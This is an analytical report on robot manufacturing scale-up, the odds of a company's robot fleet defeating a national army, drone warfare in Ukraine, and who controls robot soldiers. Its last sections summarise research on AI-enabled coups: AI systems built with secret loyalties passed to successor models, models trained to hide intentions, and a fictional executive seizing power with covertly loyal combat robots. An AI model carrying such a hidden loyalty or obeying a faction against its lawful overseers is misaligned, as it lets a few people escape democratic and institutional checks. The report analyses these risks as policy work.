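A company might save years by converting existing factories instead of building new ones. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd estimates what the world's car industry could produce if it switched to robots. The industry makes about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kilograms each is 135 billion kilograms of machinery. A humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms, so if the conversion were 50 per cent efficient, the same factories could make roughly 840 million robots a year, which Todd rounds to a billion. He thinks they might reach that rate in under five years.

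Low costs would drive demand. Todd puts the price of a humanoid at about $100,000 and assumes it falls by 20 per cent each time production doubles, as the price of solar power did. Ten doublings would bring it down to about $10,000. Spread over three years of continuous work, that price comes to about 40 cents an hour, before maintenance, electricity and AI. Without the car factories, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take about 17 doublings, or 17 years at one doubling a year, though he thinks very capable AI could speed this up considerably.

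Industry has converted rapidly before. Denain and Rivière found that American tank output was already growing 2.6-fold a year before the Second World War raised demand, and then grew 4.5-fold a year. Ford took 8 to 10 months to convert a plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles. But building the American synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing took four years, even with wartime urgency and government money.

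Weight is a poor measure of what a car factory can make, because a robot needs parts that a car does not. The scarcest are precision reducers, the gears in a robot's joints that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. Denain and Rivière assume that a humanoid needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million a year. That is enough for 500,000 humanoids if none go to other uses. A billion humanoids would need 6 billion reducers, or 2,000 times current annual output. Tesla seems to have met the same problem with its Optimus robot. Musk has said that almost all of its parts are new and have no existing supply chain, according to Taralej's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*, a Bulgarian news report.

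Other parts would run short later. Current supplies of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure force and position in the joints, would be enough for about 1.25 million humanoids a year, and current supplies of servo motors would be enough for about 4.5 million. Batteries and cameras would not limit production at these volumes. Reducers need not limit it for long either, because factories can make them without the clean rooms needed for chips. Denain and Rivière think output could rise 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand were strong enough.

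They then ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, that 5 to 10 million is plausible, and that more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Making 10 million a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with about 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. These figures are far below Todd's billion, but even the low end is more humanoids a year than the US has active-duty troops. The estimates mostly leave out robots that build robots, which would shorten the later stages more than the early ones.

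### Electricity, chips and minerals

Electricity would not limit a fleet the size of an army. Todd puts the power use of an Optimus at 0.3 kilowatts, so 1.3 million of them running continuously would draw about 390 megawatts, less than half the output of a typical nuclear reactor. A billion would draw 300 gigawatts, more than half the average electricity consumption of the United States. Any data centres running the robots' AI would add to both figures.

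Chips are harder to assess. Binder finds that robots and chips make up so little of an automated economy's output that even a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly slow its growth. But a new chip factory takes years to build, and robots would compete with data centres for the most advanced processors, so chips could still delay the first few doublings.

Minerals, too, would limit growth more in the short run than in the long run. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output in Binder's model, so an automated economy could pay much more for ore and keep growing. Oil is the exception, because cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. Over a few months, however, a shortage of one processed mineral can stop a production line. In April 2025 Musk told investors that Chinese export controls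 on rare-earth magnets, which robots use in their motors, had affected production of Optimus.

### Doubts about what robots can do

Factories will expand this quickly only if there is demand for the robots, and at present most buyers do not want them as workers. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) reports that Boston Dynamics has shelved a stock market listing and that Chinese regulators are slowing a rush of humanoid companies to go public. The robots will have to become much more useful before demand approaches what Todd describes.

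Some leading roboticists doubt that this will happen soon. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that developers are collecting the wrong data. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, but most companies train robots on video, which doesn't record touch. He also considers full-sized walking robots unsafe to stand near, because they use so much energy to balance and can hurt someone when they fall. Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out in *Science Robotics* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and that no comparable robot dataset exists.

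Both objections mainly concern current training methods and machines with human-like hands and legs. Binder replies that people have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, so a clever controller might manage with a simple gripper. Denain and Rivière note that warehouses and light manufacturing don't need fully dexterous hands. Wheeled machines with grippers could move freight and stack shelves, though Brooks's objection would still apply to much repair work and nursing.

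A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a fully capable prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots, and thinks no such prototype is close. The participant compares this to Waymo, whose cars already work but will take years to replace most taxis. Growing from 35,000 humanoids to 100 million in 10 to 20 years would require 11.5 doublings, or one every 10 to 21 months, which is about the same as Binder's range. The two forecasts differ far more on when capable robots will arrive than on how fast their numbers could rise afterwards.

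### How growth changes the politics

A government that notices a private fleet when it is 1 per cent of a dangerous size has 6.6 doublings in which to act. The European Union's AI Act took about 3.3 years from proposal to entry into force. In that time, a fleet that doubled every six months would grow almost a hundredfold, and one that doubled every year about tenfold. A fleet that grew at the present rate for industrial robots would grow by a third. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares very rapid technological change to everybody being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Legislatures can move faster in an emergency, but they first have to agree that there is one, and a fleet at 1 per cent of a dangerous size may not look like an emergency.

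Fast growth also increases the value of a head start. If output doubles every year, Binder points out, a country that starts two years early has four times the production. Existing factories also provide a head start, though the argument is usually made about whoever first develops advanced AI. China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025 and the United States almost 38,500, a ratio of about nine to one, or 3.2 doublings. With yearly doubling, American industry would have to start more than three years before China's to match it. If better AI let American industry double every six months while China's took a year, catching up would still take about three years.

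Where robots are installed is only a rough guide to who can make more of them, but other evidence also suggests that China is well placed to do so. Chinese manufacturers sold 195,000 industrial robots at home in 2025, nearly a third of all installations worldwide, and Unitree has about 40 per cent of the world market for four-legged robots. Building a new factory takes 6 to 9 months at best in China and usually more than two years in the West. Robotics is also central to China's current Five-Year Plan, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could achieve industrial dominance even if other countries build the most capable AI first.

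An American AI company that wanted a large fleet would therefore begin with few robots and would probably depend on Chinese parts, at least for the first few doublings. AgiBot and Unitree have the factories, but the Chinese government has great power over them and might take control of their fleets long before they could threaten it. Other countries may have more reason to worry. Chinese companies exported robots to 148 countries in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). If those robots came to do much of a country's work and still relied on their makers for updates, both the companies and Beijing might be able to pressure its government.

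## How many robots it would take to match an army

Ten million robots would outnumber the US active-duty armed forces by nearly eight to one. Today's stock of humanoid robots would have to double just over eight times to reach that number. This comparison doesn't establish whether the government's soldiers and police could defeat that many robots if one company commanded them.

With enough robots, a force might match an army even if each robot fights worse than a soldier. Robots don't get tired or afraid, and a factory can replace the ones the enemy destroys. A soldier needs months of training, whereas one software update can give a new skill to every robot of the same model. Whoever controlled such a force would have a robot military, meaning an armed force in which drones and robots, directed largely by AI, do most of what soldiers do now.

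*Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army?* (2026), a short article from the technology think tank RethinkX, applies this reasoning to countries. It argues that a robot that stocks a warehouse today could guard a fence or carry supplies for a fighting unit tomorrow, so a country that ran its economy on tens of millions of robots would already have a reserve larger than any army in history. Its robot factories could also switch to military production, as car factories did in the Second World War. However, RethinkX uses "army" to mean the capacity to form one, and accepts that a working robot would still need weapons, tougher construction and secure communications before it could fight.

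In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) similarly compare the world's mobile robots, driverless vehicles and drones with the US government's entire civilian and military workforce, and find that the machines far outnumber the people. They warn that a single software update might be enough to make millions of these machines serve an enemy. Their concern is hackers and hostile states, who would first have to break into the robots. A firm that controls the robots wouldn't need to break in, because it already sends the updates.

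Workers have always outnumbered soldiers. The American workforce is more than a hundred times the size of the active-duty forces, and most workers could learn to fire a rifle in a few weeks. To become an army, they would also need rifles, transport, officers and a shared will to fight. Robots would need much less training and no shared will to fight, but someone would still have to arm them and get them to the battle.

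### Counting the robots that could fight

Most of the ten million would never reach a battle. Suppose their maker can command half of them remotely, because the rest run on other companies' software or accept instructions only from their owners. Suppose a fifth of those have bodies suited to fighting, since an arm bolted to a factory floor can't go anywhere and a robot vacuum cleaner can't climb a kerb. And suppose the company can gather a tenth of the remainder in one place. These shares are invented, to show how quickly the count shrinks:

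| Robots | Illustrative share | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| In the whole fleet | | 10,000,000 |
| The maker can command remotely | half | 5,000,000 |
| Also suited to fighting | a fifth | 1,000,000 |
| Also able to gather in one place | a tenth | 100,000 |

Halving each share would leave 12,500 robots, while doubling each would leave 800,000. We can't infer much from the size of the fleet until we know what kinds of robots it contains and who can instruct them.

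Gathering the robots might be the hardest part. At 50 robots to a lorry, moving 100,000 would take 2,000 loads, which police and intelligence services would almost certainly notice. The robots would also have to leave the ports and warehouses where they worked, which would stop the production that gives the company its economic leverage.

An army's head count also overstates how many soldiers it can send to one place. The Americans on active duty include clerks, mechanics, ships' crews and troops stationed abroad. In the first days of a crisis, a government might get only 50,000 soldiers to a given city, so it is fairer to compare 100,000 robots with those 50,000 soldiers than with everyone on active duty.

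### Lanchester's laws

To make that comparison, we need a way to weigh numbers against quality. Lanchester's laws, proposed by the British engineer Frederick Lanchester in 1914, are two equations that relate numbers and individual effectiveness to the outcome of a battle. Let R be the number of robots and S the number of soldiers, and let r and s be the effectiveness of one robot and one soldier. Effectiveness combines the ability to shoot and the ability to survive.

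The linear law describes a series of one-on-one duels between similar fighters, according to *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019), which applies Lanchester's method to the Battle of Kursk in the Second World War. In a narrow pass, for example, only the front rank can fight, and everyone behind has to wait. The law also fits artillery that fires into an area without aiming at anyone in particular. Losses follow

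dR/dt = −sRS and dS/dt = −rRS

Dividing the first equation by the second shows that robot losses and soldier losses are in the fixed ratio of s to r. So rR − sS stays constant throughout the battle, and the side with the larger product of numbers and effectiveness wins.

The square law is for aimed fire. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) sets out its assumptions, which are that the two forces are exposed to each other, that every unit can target the enemy and that no reinforcements arrive. Each side's losses then depend only on how many enemies are shooting at it:

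dR/dt = −sS and dS/dt = −rR

Now rR² − sS² stays constant, so a larger force has two advantages. It does more damage, and each loss takes away a smaller fraction of its strength.

With 100,000 robots and 50,000 soldiers, the linear law gives parity when 100,000 × r equals 50,000 × s, so each robot has to be half as effective as a soldier. Under the square law, parity comes when 100,000² × r equals 50,000² × s, and a quarter is enough. If each side fights until the other has nobody left, the results are these:

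| Effectiveness of one robot, with a soldier as 1 | Linear law | Square law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 robots left | 86,600 robots left |
| 1/2 | draw | 70,700 robots left |
| 1/4 | 25,000 soldiers left | draw |
| 1/10 | 40,000 soldiers left | 38,700 soldiers left |

A draw here means that both forces dwindle towards nothing, as *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) shows for the square law. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) points out that a modest increase in numbers can make up for poor fighters when both sides can aim, but not in a series of duels.

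The assumptions about the fleet matter more than the choice of law. If only 12,500 robots could gather, each would have to be as effective as 4 soldiers under the linear law and 16 under the square law. With 800,000 robots, each would need only 1/16 of a soldier's effectiveness under the linear law and 1/256 under the square law. Future robots might be better fighters than people, since a machine could aim in a fraction of a second and would have no life to protect.

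Under the square law, the robots also have to fight together. If each robot is a quarter as effective as a soldier, 100,000 robots should draw with 50,000 soldiers. But if the soldiers can fight the robots 50,000 at a time, they win both battles and have about 35,000 people left. A company whose robots worked all over the country would therefore have to assemble them before the army could attack them in smaller groups.

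### What the equations leave out

Both laws describe two isolated forces that wear each other down predictably. Real battles are often unpredictable, as *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) acknowledges. At Narva in 1700, about 10,000 Swedes attacked some 35,000 Russians under cover of a snowstorm and routed them. A company could gain a similar advantage if its robots were already working inside ministries and barracks as cleaners or porters when they received the order to attack.

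Which law applies depends on the terrain. In a city, walls and narrow streets keep most of a large force from shooting at any one moment, so the fighting is closer to a series of duels. Soldiers hidden in buildings may be able to aim at robots that can only fire back into the general area, which favours the soldiers. A military rule of thumb is that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength. If the rule holds for robots, a company would need far fewer of them to guard its own data centres against the police than to capture a capital.

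Differences in weapons can outweigh numbers. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) simulated one drone swarm attacking another. The attackers' effective numbers rose 10- to 100-fold once the defenders' weapons range fell below a critical length. The result applies only to the simulated scenario, and the threshold was not obvious in advance because every equation for weapons losses was smooth. A commander who relied on Lanchester's laws might also fail to predict such a threshold.

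Robots also need power. Phantom 2, a humanoid that the American company Foundation is developing for military use, has a 3 kilowatt-hour battery, according to a Turkish news report, DonanımHaber's *Savaş alanında yeni dönem*. If Phantom 2 uses as much power as Todd estimates for Tesla's Optimus, the battery would last ten hours. Somebody would then have to bring generators and fuel to the robots, or take them back to charge, while the army tried to prevent it.

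The government could attack communications too, by jamming radio signals or cutting the cables to the company's data centres. Robots with enough onboard computing power could keep operating without these links, though they might coordinate less well. Government aircraft could also bomb factories, charging depots and any place where robots gathered. To prevent this, the company would need air defences, which are much harder to pass off as civilian equipment than warehouse robots are.

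Nuclear weapons are less useful to a government here than they seem, because it could hardly use them against robots in its own capital, and everyone would know this. They might matter more if the company were based abroad and a foreign state were protecting it.

Some of the soldiers might also refuse to fight. East Germany's security forces had far more weapons than the crowds protesting in 1989, yet they mostly held their fire, and the regime fell. If 20,000 of the 50,000 soldiers obeyed orders, each robot would need only one twenty-fifth of a soldier's effectiveness to match them under the square law. The robots' software might prevent them from refusing on grounds of conscience, but it could also fail in all of them at once.

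### What drones have done in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is better evidence than any equation, because both sides fight with huge numbers of cheap machines. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through video goggles and usually crashes into the target. Seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, according to *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army (Molloy, 2026). By 2025, more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year.

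Other counts are lower. TechRadar's *L'Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque* (2026) cites independent analysts' estimates that Ukraine made about 4 million flying and naval drones in 2025 and could make 5 to 6 million in 2026. Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, said the plan for 2026 was 8 to 9 million FPV drones alone, according to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). Even the lowest of these figures is far larger than the number of soldiers on either side.

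Latvia's intelligence service attributes 70 to 80 per cent of casualties on both sides of the war in Ukraine to drones, according to Dagens' *Report states that one kind of weapon is responsible*. Ukraine's Defence Ministry claims that its drones killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and late October 2026. In September they accounted for 32,739 of 46,230 Russian losses, or about 70 per cent, according to Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026). These are Ukraine's figures for its enemy's losses, although the ministry says it has video of each one.

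A few people can therefore do a great deal of damage. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, told *The Economist* that his units cause more than a third of Russian losses with 2 per cent of the army's personnel, according to Dagens' *Up to 9 out of 10 Russian soldiers killed* (2026). This supports the numbers argument, because a company has few people but might have many machines. However, the 2 per cent excludes the people who build the drones and the soldiers who hold the ground where the drones are launched.

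The drones have not won the war for either side, and the Latvian service concluded that they make a strategic breakthrough less likely. Near the front, a zone about 20 kilometres deep has become so dangerous that Russia has largely stopped attacking with tanks. In April 2026, by Ukrainian counts, Russia lost 35,203 soldiers killed or seriously wounded and gained 141 square kilometres, according to Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war* (2026). Large numbers of drones have made it easier to stop an army than to take territory. This might help a company keep the state out of its factories, but would help much less if the company wanted to rule the country.

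A defender can also hit back at a force that gathers in one place. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, explains that troops in neighbouring sectors can now fire at an attacker from a long way off. An attacker who masses against a weak point may therefore meet fire from a much larger force. The 100,000 robots would have to assemble to use their numbers, which would make them very vulnerable to this fire.

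### Jamming, losses and supply

RUSI's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* found that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the pilot's skill. A major cause was jamming, which cuts the radio link between pilot and drone. Russian troops also protect vehicles and positions with nets, spaced bars and short-range jammers, which is partly why RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with 'Drones'* advises against depending on drones alone.

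Longer-range strikes also lose most of their drones. About 10 per cent reach their targets through Russian air defences, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. The same report describes how quickly a defender can adapt. Nearly 70 per cent of Ukraine's American-made guided rockets hit their targets in 2022, but the rate fell to around 30 per cent in the next two years and was often about 8 per cent in 2025.

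Drone makers also adapt to jamming. Molloy reports that most FPV drones used two main radio frequencies in 2023, but by 2025 they used a range from 300 to 1,200 megahertz, which was too wide for the available jammers to cover. Jamming has no effect on other drones because they are connected to the pilot by an optical fibre thinner than fishing line instead of by radio. Russia first used these in large numbers in its Kursk region, where Ukrainian troops relied on a single supply road. Ukraine lost 25 per cent more vehicles there than Russia did and withdrew in March 2025, according to Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*. A robot force that depended on one road or one charging depot would have the same weakness.

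The fibre has become scarce. Its price rose from about $4 to nearly $30 a kilometre, so the cable for a drone with a 30-kilometre range can cost almost $1,000. China makes more than half the world's supply, and Russia can buy it more easily than Ukraine because it orders centrally and in bulk, according to UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine* (2026), a summary of *Financial Times* reporting. A company at war with its own government might find such parts much harder to buy than Russia or Ukraine does.

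If losses were high, robots would have to be replaced continually, like ammunition. Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month on average in 2025, by Molloy's figures. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 would last about two weeks. This comparison is pessimistic, because most FPV drones fly only once, while a robot with a rifle could fight repeatedly. But in a long war, a company's monthly production would matter more than the number of robots it started with, and its factories would be easy to find.

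Older weapons still matter. Ukraine has been shooting down nearly 60 per cent of Russia's newest jet-powered drones, with crewed fighter aircraft playing a key part, according to UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones*. A company with only robots would have nothing comparable to these aircraft.

### What ground robots and humanoids can do

Flying drones can kill people, but somebody still has to hold buildings and guard prisoners. Ukraine now uses ground robots for some of this work. These robots completed 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, about a thousand a day, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Most were simple deliveries of food and ammunition.

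A few ground robots have fought. Late in 2025, Ukrainian officers said that one armed with a machine gun had held a position for 45 days with no soldiers beside it. People controlled it remotely, and repaired and reloaded it every 48 hours (Kirichenko, 2026, *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*). In April 2026, President Zelenskyy announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry. Ukrainian troops captured another this way near Kupiansk in early May, according to *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (News Anyway, 2026).

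Each was a single position, and soldiers were steering the machines from farther back. In 2025 Oleksandr Yabchanka, a captain in a battalion that uses ground robots, said that the robots had reduced the risk to his soldiers but not the number he needed, because every robot requires a crew (reported in Finnish in Verkkouutiset, *Näin taistelurobotit moukaroivat hyökkääjää*). Better AI might let one person direct many robots. A company would need that, because if 100,000 robots each required even one operator, it would have to recruit 100,000 people willing to fight their own government.

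The US Marine Corps has tested a four-legged robot with an anti-tank rocket launcher, and China's army showed one with a rifle during a 2024 exercise in Cambodia. RethinkX notes that several armies have modified commercial robots from Unitree, although Unitree says it did not authorise this. A civilian robot can therefore carry a gun, but demonstrations are weak evidence of how it would perform under fire.

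Armed humanoids are at an earlier stage. In May 2026 Foundation released a video of its Phantom robot loading a mortar. The robot moved "gingerly", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Armed robots are on the horizon*. In February the company had sent two Phantoms to Ukraine, where they carried supplies and did reconnaissance. Its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, said that tests with weapons might begin in 2027. He thinks humanoids could go into buildings and other places that drones can't easily enter, but doesn't expect them to replace drones.

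Foundation says it has research contracts worth $24 million with the US Army, Navy and Air Force, and it hopes to make at least 40,000 robots a year by the end of 2027. Its first model could carry only 25 to 30 kilograms, and the trials led the company to make the next one stronger and more resistant to water and falls. A Ukrainian report on the trials, bzh.life's *В Україну відправили двох гуманоїдних роботів Phantom*, adds that a humanoid uses about 20 motors to move and that a minor fault in one can disable the robot. Ryan Gariepy, who founded the Canadian company Clearpath Robotics and opposes autonomous weapons, says that such machines "fail in unexpected ways". No humanoid has yet shown that it can do an infantry soldier's job, so a realistic estimate of its effectiveness would be near the bottom of the table of battle outcomes, or below it.

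### Governments can have robots too

In a fight between machines of similar quality, the larger force would probably win if most of the machines could reach the fight and neither side could destroy the other's factories. Superior numbers could also defeat a human army if the robots were good enough and arrived before the army had organised itself. Numbers would matter much less if the government had warning, because it could then use its aircraft, cut off supplies and attack the robots before they assembled.

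The government could also buy its own robots. In Ukraine, private companies make most of the drones, and the state is their main customer. The Defence Ministry ordered 5.5 times as many drones in the first part of 2026 as in the same period of 2025, and deliveries rose almost 3.7-fold, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026). By August the ministry had also signed contracts for more than 22,000 ground robots, according to *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026). The orders go to hundreds of suppliers, so no single supplier controls the whole force.

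In an emergency, a government might commandeer robots that other people own. In the hypothetical fleet of ten million, the company can't command five million. The government might be able to take control of these through their owners or rival suppliers. If the same shares were fit to fight and able to gather as among the company's robots, the government would have 100,000 robots as well as its 50,000 soldiers, and the company would have no advantage in numbers.

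This would work only if the robots accepted the government's instructions, so before the fighting began, the army would need either suppliers independent of the company or control over the robots' updates.

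## Whom robot soldiers obey, and what is lost when soldiers cannot refuse

Whoever controls a robot army's software updates largely decides whose orders it follows. A government can train, pay and punish human soldiers, but each one still decides whether to obey. Soldiers' refusal to obey has sometimes protected citizens from their government, or a government from its generals.

### How soldiers limit their commanders

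If a president orders the army to surround parliament, the order goes from the defence minister to a general and then to several colonels, who need drivers, signallers and troops to carry it out. Any of these people can refuse, and those who are afraid to refuse can delay or warn a journalist. A single objection can matter a great deal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions the Soviet naval officer Arkhipov. During the Cuban missile crisis, his captain wrongly believed that war had broken out, and Arkhipov talked him out of launching a nuclear torpedo.

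The law gives soldiers a further reason to refuse. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) discusses a hypothetical case from a US Supreme Court dissent, in which a president orders Navy commandos to assassinate a political rival. Even if the president had immunity, the commandos would have a legal duty to refuse and could go to prison for obeying, a threat that would not deter a team of AI agents.

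Replacing all these people with copies of one AI system might make an order much more likely to get through. If an order has to pass through 20 officers, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing, it gets through only 12 per cent of the time. Twenty copies of the same AI model would probably all make the same decision, so with a 10 per cent chance of refusal, the order would get through 90 per cent of the time. The 12 per cent figure is too low for real officers, because they watch one another and so don't decide independently. The uniformity of AI copies could also be an advantage, because a model that reliably refused such orders would refuse them in every robot.

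### Why soldiers change sides together

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect everyone else to do. Few soldiers want to fight others from their own country, so in a coup most of them want to be on the winning side, whichever that is. Tom Davidson summarises the book in Filan's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

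Suppose officers will join a coup only if they think it has at least a 60 per cent chance of success. They normally put the chance at 5 per cent, so nobody joins, even if they all despise the government. If a radio broadcast convinces them that the chance is 80 per cent, they all join, even if they despise the plotters. Both outcomes are stable, because in each case the officers' expectations come true.

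This explains why plotters seize radio stations and well-known buildings, and why they try to keep their claims believable. They also commonly call the senior commanders together and announce that everyone in the room supports the coup. If nobody objects, each commander has reason to think the others agree. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could be enough, provided the rest can't find out what their colleagues really want.

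The coup attempt in Moscow in August 1991 failed because soldiers refused to attack the Russian parliament. The plotters included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service, so they had formal command of most of the country's armed units. They confined President Gorbachev to his holiday home, announced that he was too ill to govern and sent tanks into the capital. But they failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who denounced them from the top of a tank, and the evening news showed it. The plotters planned to storm the parliament building on the second night. Officers of Alpha, the KGB's commando unit, would not take part, and several army commanders also held back. The defence minister withdrew the troops the next day and the coup collapsed. Accounts differ on who refused first and how openly, but the plotters had enough firepower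 to take the building.

People can also withdraw their cooperation after a coup has succeeded. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic government because so many parts of society were dissatisfied with military rule. A regime with enough automated labour might replace the people who stopped cooperating instead of giving up power.

Robots that acted only on authenticated orders would take no part in Singh's game. A false broadcast wouldn't sway them, so a robot army might be harder to turn against its government than a human one. Many governments would welcome that. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for Forethought (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), puts the number of successful coups between 1950 and 2010 at more than 200. But the few people who could command the robots or change their software would no longer have to convince anyone else.

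### Open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, stage a coup in an established democracy. Their argument depends on future AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. Much of it also depends on robots that can fully replace soldiers, which no army has yet.

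One danger is that AI systems in the army and civil service might openly obey a single leader. At present, military AI systems follow instructions, and their human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. If the operators disappear and nobody changes the systems, the systems will follow unlawful instructions as readily as lawful ones. A president could argue that military robots ought to obey the commander-in-chief. Davidson told Filan that this would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but he wasn't confident the text rules it out. During a war, or when one seemed close, a government might deploy robots before anyone had settled whom they should obey.

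An AI system could instead have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition built into it to serve one person or group against its official users. Davidson and colleagues think that executives of AI companies are most likely to create one, though officials, senior employees and foreign states might also try. If AI systems did most of the work of designing their successors, one generation could pass the loyalty on to the next, and eventually to the systems that the company supplied to the army, whose own inspections might then come too late.

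In April 2025 they judged that it would be very difficult to give a prominent AI system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. Researchers had trained models to hide their intentions, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. Both concealment and detection should improve as AI advances, and it is unclear which will improve faster.

The remaining danger is that only a few people might have access to the most capable AI. Many employees of AI companies can now use the newest models, but the companies may restrict dangerous models to fewer people, and they will need fewer researchers if AI takes over the research. An executive might then have far better strategic advice and hacking tools than any official trying to supervise the company. If many people had the same systems, they could use them to keep one another in check.

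A fictional scenario in the report combines all three dangers. In 2030 the US government puts all advanced AI development into one project led by Dr Nathan Reeves. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and uses them to make later systems secretly loyal to him. The armed forces buy those systems because no outside body is advanced enough to detect this loyalty. When the president escalates a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House, and the generals can't override his orders. His plot depends on having no rival project and no colleagues left who might report him.

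### Three routes to power

Someone with these advantages might take over an existing force. A leader could do so openly if the robots answered to him alone, and an executive could do so if they were secretly loyal to him. Someone with much better hacking tools than anyone else's might also seize control of some robots and disable others. Each method requires the state to have already automated at least part of its army. Davidson told Filan that secret loyalty in a tenth of the robots could be enough if the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis. A rule that robots must stay out of politics could therefore let a small disloyal force win.

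A company could also build a force of its own, even if the state's army had no robots. In another invented scenario from Davidson and colleagues, an AI company earns trillions of dollars and comes to own robots that can do almost any job and a vast number of factories. When the government, fearing a monopoly, moves to split up the company, the chief executive has the robots make tiny drones that attack senior officials and soldiers. This is the most direct route from controlling production to overthrowing a government, but it works only if the company builds the force before the government can detect and stop it, and if the force is strong enough to keep the army from intervening.

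Someone who already holds office could dismantle the checks on their power without robot soldiers. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a president could have every opponent's taxes audited. AI systems could also replace officials who might leak a plan or resign over it, which would be especially dangerous in an electoral commission. Davidson gives Venezuela as an example of checks being dismantled from within without AI. It was a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but most observers considered it authoritarian by 2020.

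Arms manufacturers already make the equipment needed for a coup but don't supply the soldiers, and Davidson told Filan that he knew of none that had staged one. He gives two reasons. The soldiers who use the weapons are committed to the rule of law, and armies buy from several manufacturers, which would all have to collude. Autonomous weapons would remove the first obstacle, and the dominance of a single AI company might remove the second. The nearest precedent he offers is the "banana republic", where an American fruit company arranged a coup in a much poorer country. He guesses that there is about a 10 per cent chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, but calls the number "very made up".

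### Who gains under each arrangement

Suppose that a future government has 100,000 robot soldiers. Who gains from them depends largely on who controls their software:

| Who controls the software and updates | Who gains | Against whom |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier | Its executives | The government and its generals |
| The military alone | The president or a senior commander | Suppliers, the legislature, the courts and citizens |
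| Several bodies together | The legislature, the courts and rival suppliers | Any single commander or supplier |

If the supplier keeps control, the army gives the robots their daily orders but the company writes and approves every update. This replaces the risk that soldiers will refuse with the risk that the company will. The company could coerce the government without turning the robots against ministers, for example by declining to repair a fault during a war until it was granted an exemption from some law. Switching to another supplier would probably take a long time, because armies already find their software slow and difficult to replace.

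Supplier control can also protect citizens. If a president ordered the robots to attack protesters, a company whose contract forbade this could refuse, much as Anthropic has set limits on military use of its models. Davidson and colleagues point out that a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own. But nobody elected the company's executives, and the same control would let them block a lawful operation they disliked.

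The army might therefore insist on holding the software itself and making all the changes. If the army had enough engineers to do this well, the company would lose most of its leverage. The president would then have much more power over companies and, if the robots obeyed him without question, over everyone else. Davidson told Filan that a president would find it very hard to get American soldiers' active help in a coup because they are so committed to the Constitution. He noted that President Trump had met friction when he wanted the military's help in deterring protests.

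Davidson doesn't expect a president with a robot army to use more violence than necessary. The robots might clear one protest without killing many people, and opponents would see that neither crowds nor courts could stop him. He could then ignore other limits on his power one at a time. Full military control of the robots would not remove a secret loyalty that was already in the software when the army received it. The company would officially have no access, but one of its executives might still have final control over the robots.

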